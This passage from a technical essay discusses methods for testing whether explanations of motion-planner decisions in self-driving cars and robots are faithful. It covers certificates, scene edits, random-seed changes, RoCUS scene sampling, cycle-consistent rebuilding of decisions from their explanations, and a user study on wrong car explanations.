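For comparison, Khan wrote a post-hoc explainer that inspects the finished schedule, considers each imaging opportunity separately and reports what blocks the most promising one. For two of the seven requests, it cited a missing ground contact when storage was the cause, so an operator might have paid for a contact that didn't help. For three others, the missing contact blocked one type of satellite and full storage blocked the other, but the explainer named only the missing contact.

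These numbers come from one small case that Khan constructed, and the certificates served as the correct answers, so the post-hoc explainer could at best have matched them. The three incomplete answers also seem less harmful than Khan suggests in warning that incomplete reasons lead to repairs that have no effect. According to the paper, removing either cause makes these three requests possible, so an operator who added the missing contact would have got her image, though she wouldn't have known that extra storage would also have worked.

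A more serious problem arises when either of two constraints would rule out a manoeuvre on its own, as the solid centre line and the oncoming traffic each ruled out overtaking. If the method removes the line first, overtaking is still impossible, so it discards the line and the certificate contains only the traffic. Starting with the traffic would leave only the line. Either certificate is sound and minimal when we check the cited constraint by itself, but clearing the traffic would not let the car overtake. Khan's last step, repairing the cited cause and solving the whole problem again, would catch this.

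Khan's certificates can refute a difference claim about a constraint, but they can't test the process claim, since two solvers that search in different ways would get the same certificate from the same model. They also require a solver that can prove that no solution exists, which a planner that searches at random can't do. A motion planner with a fixed list of candidates can do the equivalent by recording which constraint removed each one.

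### Changing the scene

If the engineer can't inspect the planner's internals, she can change its inputs. "It slowed to keep clear of the cyclist" implies that the car would have kept its speed if the cyclist hadn't been there. In the earlier example of the bend, the car slows to 10 m/s with or without the cyclist, so this test refutes the difference claim. Kenny and colleagues ran the same kind of test by removing the traffic cone.

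Deleting the cyclist also deletes everything the planner computes from her, including clearance, collision risk and any rule about passing distance. If the car then keeps its speed, she affected the decision, but the engineer doesn't know which objective was responsible, or whether any objective was.

Smaller changes tell her more. Suppose a second planner has the same three candidates and the same costs for speed and lateral acceleration. It has no clearance cost, but it discards any trajectory that comes within 1.6 metres of a cyclist. Both planners choose C, and both drive straight past if we delete the cyclist. Now suppose we move her sideways, away from the car, and leave the candidates where they are:

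| Cyclist moved by | Planner that weighs clearance | Planner with the 1.6-metre rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | C | C |
| 0.2 m | C | A |
| 0.5 m | A | A |
| 0.9 m | A | B |
| 1.0 m | B | B |

If the car swings out after the cyclist has moved 20 centimetres, its planner isn't weighing clearance as the explanation describes. A graded test can therefore refute a claim about the planner's process that a simple deletion can't. Passing the test is good evidence for the claim but not proof, because another mechanism could switch at the same distances.

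The edited scene also has to make sense. If a van was swerving around the cyclist and the engineer deletes only the cyclist, the van now swerves for no reason. The planner may still slow down, but for the van, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the cyclist had made no difference.

### Changing the seed, the starting guess or the time limit

The third kind of test keeps the objectives and the scene the same and changes only the search, by giving the planner a different random seed, a different starting guess or more time. If the decision changes, the objectives alone did not determine it. In the box example, this test refutes the process claim that the planner compared left with right.

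Randomness can also make the removal test give the wrong result. Suppose a planner slows the car in 70% of runs, whether or not its cost function includes a comfort term. To explain one drive in which the car slowed, an engineer deletes the comfort term and reruns the planner once. There is a 30% chance that the car keeps its speed, and she would then attribute the slowing to a term that has no effect on it.

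She can avoid this by using the same random numbers in both runs. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this for a planner that builds its path by growing a tree towards random points. All the randomness is in the sequence of points, so a program that stores and reuses the sequence always gets the same path for the same scene. It draws new points only if the planner needs more than it has stored. Repeating the comparison with many sequences is still worthwhile, since a term may matter under some and not others.

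Getting the same decision under every seed doesn't show that the named objectives caused it. A planner that slows because of a bend will slow under every seed, and the explanation "it slowed for the cyclist" will still be false. Changing the seed also leaves other parts of the search unchanged, such as the grid spacing or the six-second horizon that kept a car behind a cyclist.

### Searching for revealing situations

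All of these tests start from a particular decision, and an explanation that holds there may fail on the next street. RoCUS looks for situations worth testing. The user picks a measure of behaviour, such as clearance, and a target value, and the program searches for scenes that are reasonably common and in which the robot comes close to the target. In its simplest form, it samples each scene s with a probability proportional to

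π(s) · exp(−(b(s) − b\*)² / 2σ²)

where π(s) is how common the scene is, b(s) is the clearance the robot has in it, b\* is the target and σ sets how close a match has to be. The program changes a scene slightly, runs the robot in it, and keeps or rejects the change according to this formula.

Suppose the target is zero clearance and σ is 0.5. One scene has a probability of 0.1 and a clearance of 1.0, and another has a probability of 0.001 and a clearance of 0.2. The first will appear about 15 times as often as the second, although the robot gets closer to an obstacle in the second. Zhou and colleagues want likely scenes to be favored in this way, because an engineer learns little about a city car from how it swerves around a farm animal at 60 mph.

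They distinguish intentional behaviour, which the objective asks for, from emergent behaviour, which it doesn't. Their tests with a simulated robot crossing a square arena show how similar the two can look. These are average distances to the nearest obstacle, in an arena 2.4 units wide:

| Controller | Ordinary scenes | Scenes sampled for low clearance | Scenes sampled for high clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
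| Formula that deflects the robot around obstacles | 0.309 | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Network that imitates example paths | 0.262 | 0.218 | 0.387 |
| Random tree | 0.312 | 0.241 | 0.442 |

The random-tree planner searches only for a collision-free path and does not reward extra distance from obstacles. Yet its average clearance in ordinary scenes is practically the same as that of the formula, which actively steers the robot around obstacles. An observer who attributed both clearances to an objective of keeping away from obstacles would be wrong about the random tree.

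A search of this kind can refute a general score claim, such as "this planner always leaves plenty of room", but it can't by itself test the difference claim or the process claim. When Zhou and colleagues searched for low clearance with the deflecting formula, they found scenes with obstacles crowded around the start and the goal. The robot had to pass close to them, so its low clearance there doesn't show that clearance had no influence.

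An engineer can still use the search to find where to intervene. In scenes where the imitating network stayed close to a straight line, it mostly passed obstacles on the left, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to chance in its training data or training. Mirroring such a scene would test an explanation that cites the obstacles. If the explanation is correct, the robot should pass on the right in the mirrored scene. The robot also kept close to obstacles because the example paths did.

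Zhou and colleagues suggest using the method to compare two versions of a controller. An engineer could use it to compare a planner with and without its clearance term, searching for common scenes in which the explanation cites clearance but both versions choose the same trajectory. This would be slow, since each of Zhou and colleagues' searches took one to three hours to run 10,000 samples, but it has to be done only once before the car goes on the road.

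### Rebuilding the decision from its explanation

Another test examines the explanation without altering the planner. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if and only if the original it describes can be rebuilt from the explanation alone. In the paper, the originals come from software that checks whether a process obeys a rule. One might list the seven steps by which a bank's compliance process gets from one named stage to another. A neural network turns this list into English, a second network turns the English back into a list, and an ordinary program compares the two lists fact by fact.

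On 420 test cases, 90.0% of the trained networks' explanations contained no wrong fact, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general language models. The comparison favours the trained networks, because for many cases they produced 37 versions and the one that preserved the most facts was kept, while the language models had a single attempt. With one setting for every case, the networks' figure was 61.7%. The count is also more lenient than the definition, because an explanation can pass with some facts missing as long as none is wrong.

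Two networks trained together could develop a code that people can't read. To check for this, Rodriguez and colleagues shuffled the words of each explanation before passing it to the second network, and the number of correct results fell from 259 to 26. Swapping two stage names left 72 correct. The second network therefore seems to rely on the text, although it also makes mistakes with about 3.6% of correct explanations.

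This test can't be exact for trajectories. Lists of named stages can be checked for an exact match, but a trajectory consists of positions and times that can take any value, so countless trajectories fit "it slowed to 5.5 m/s and passed at 1.8 metres". Someone has to decide how close the rebuilt trajectory must be to the original, and that choice can determine whether the explanation passes. Numbers were a problem even in the test's original setting, where Rodriguez and colleagues left out one type of certificate because their network could not copy counts reliably.

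Parts of a planner's record are discrete, such as which candidate won, which ones a constraint removed and which objectives favoured the winner. An engineer could apply the test exactly to those parts, but they don't determine the choice. Clearance and lateral acceleration favoured C over A, and speed favoured A. That would also be true if A had won. To reconstruct the choice, she also needs the totals, each to within 0.075, as in the earlier rounding calculation.

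The record that the explanation has to reproduce also matters. If the explanation only has to reproduce the trajectory, it can pass by describing the motion well, without giving any reason for it. If it has to reproduce the planner's table of costs, a mismatch can refute a score claim or a process claim about which terms the planner added. But this test can't show what the planner would have done without one of those terms.

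### Why ratings don't measure faithfulness

It is much easier to ask passengers whether they like an explanation than to run any of these tests. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, measured how people react when a car's explanations are wrong. Their 232 participants watched short videos of simulated drives. Each person saw nine situations three times, with identical driving but different explanations. In one situation, the car braked for a pedestrian, and the three explanations were:

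- accurate: the car is braking because a pedestrian is crossing
- wrong reason: the car is braking because a cyclist is crossing
- wrong action and reason: the car is merging right because a cyclist is crossing

After each video, participants gave several ratings from 0 to 10 and said whether they would rather rely on the car or take control. The averages are:

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
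|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

So people notice errors and dislike them, at least when they see the same scene three times with differently worded explanations. Participants' confidence in the driving also fell when the explanations contained errors, although the driving never changed. Trust ratings therefore mix opinions about the explanation with opinions about the car. Ratings also depend on who is answering, since participants who trusted self-driving cars more at the start tended to be more satisfied with the explanations (a correlation of 0.49).

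The participants could spot these errors because they could see the pedestrian, so they were checking the explanations against the street, not against a planner. Kaufman and colleagues wrote all the explanations themselves, so even the accurate ones were accurate only about what the car did and what was in front of it. Participants would presumably be just as satisfied with a false reason that matched what they saw, like the child chasing a ball in the earlier example. Users may also miss errors that are harder to see. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to believe wrong explanations.

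A faithful explanation can even get low ratings. If perception had labelled the pedestrian as a cyclist, "braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" would correctly report what the planner received. In this study, explanations with that kind of error scored about half as high on satisfaction as accurate ones. A company that adjusted its explanations to please passengers would end up saying "pedestrian", which would hide the perception error from an engineer reading them.
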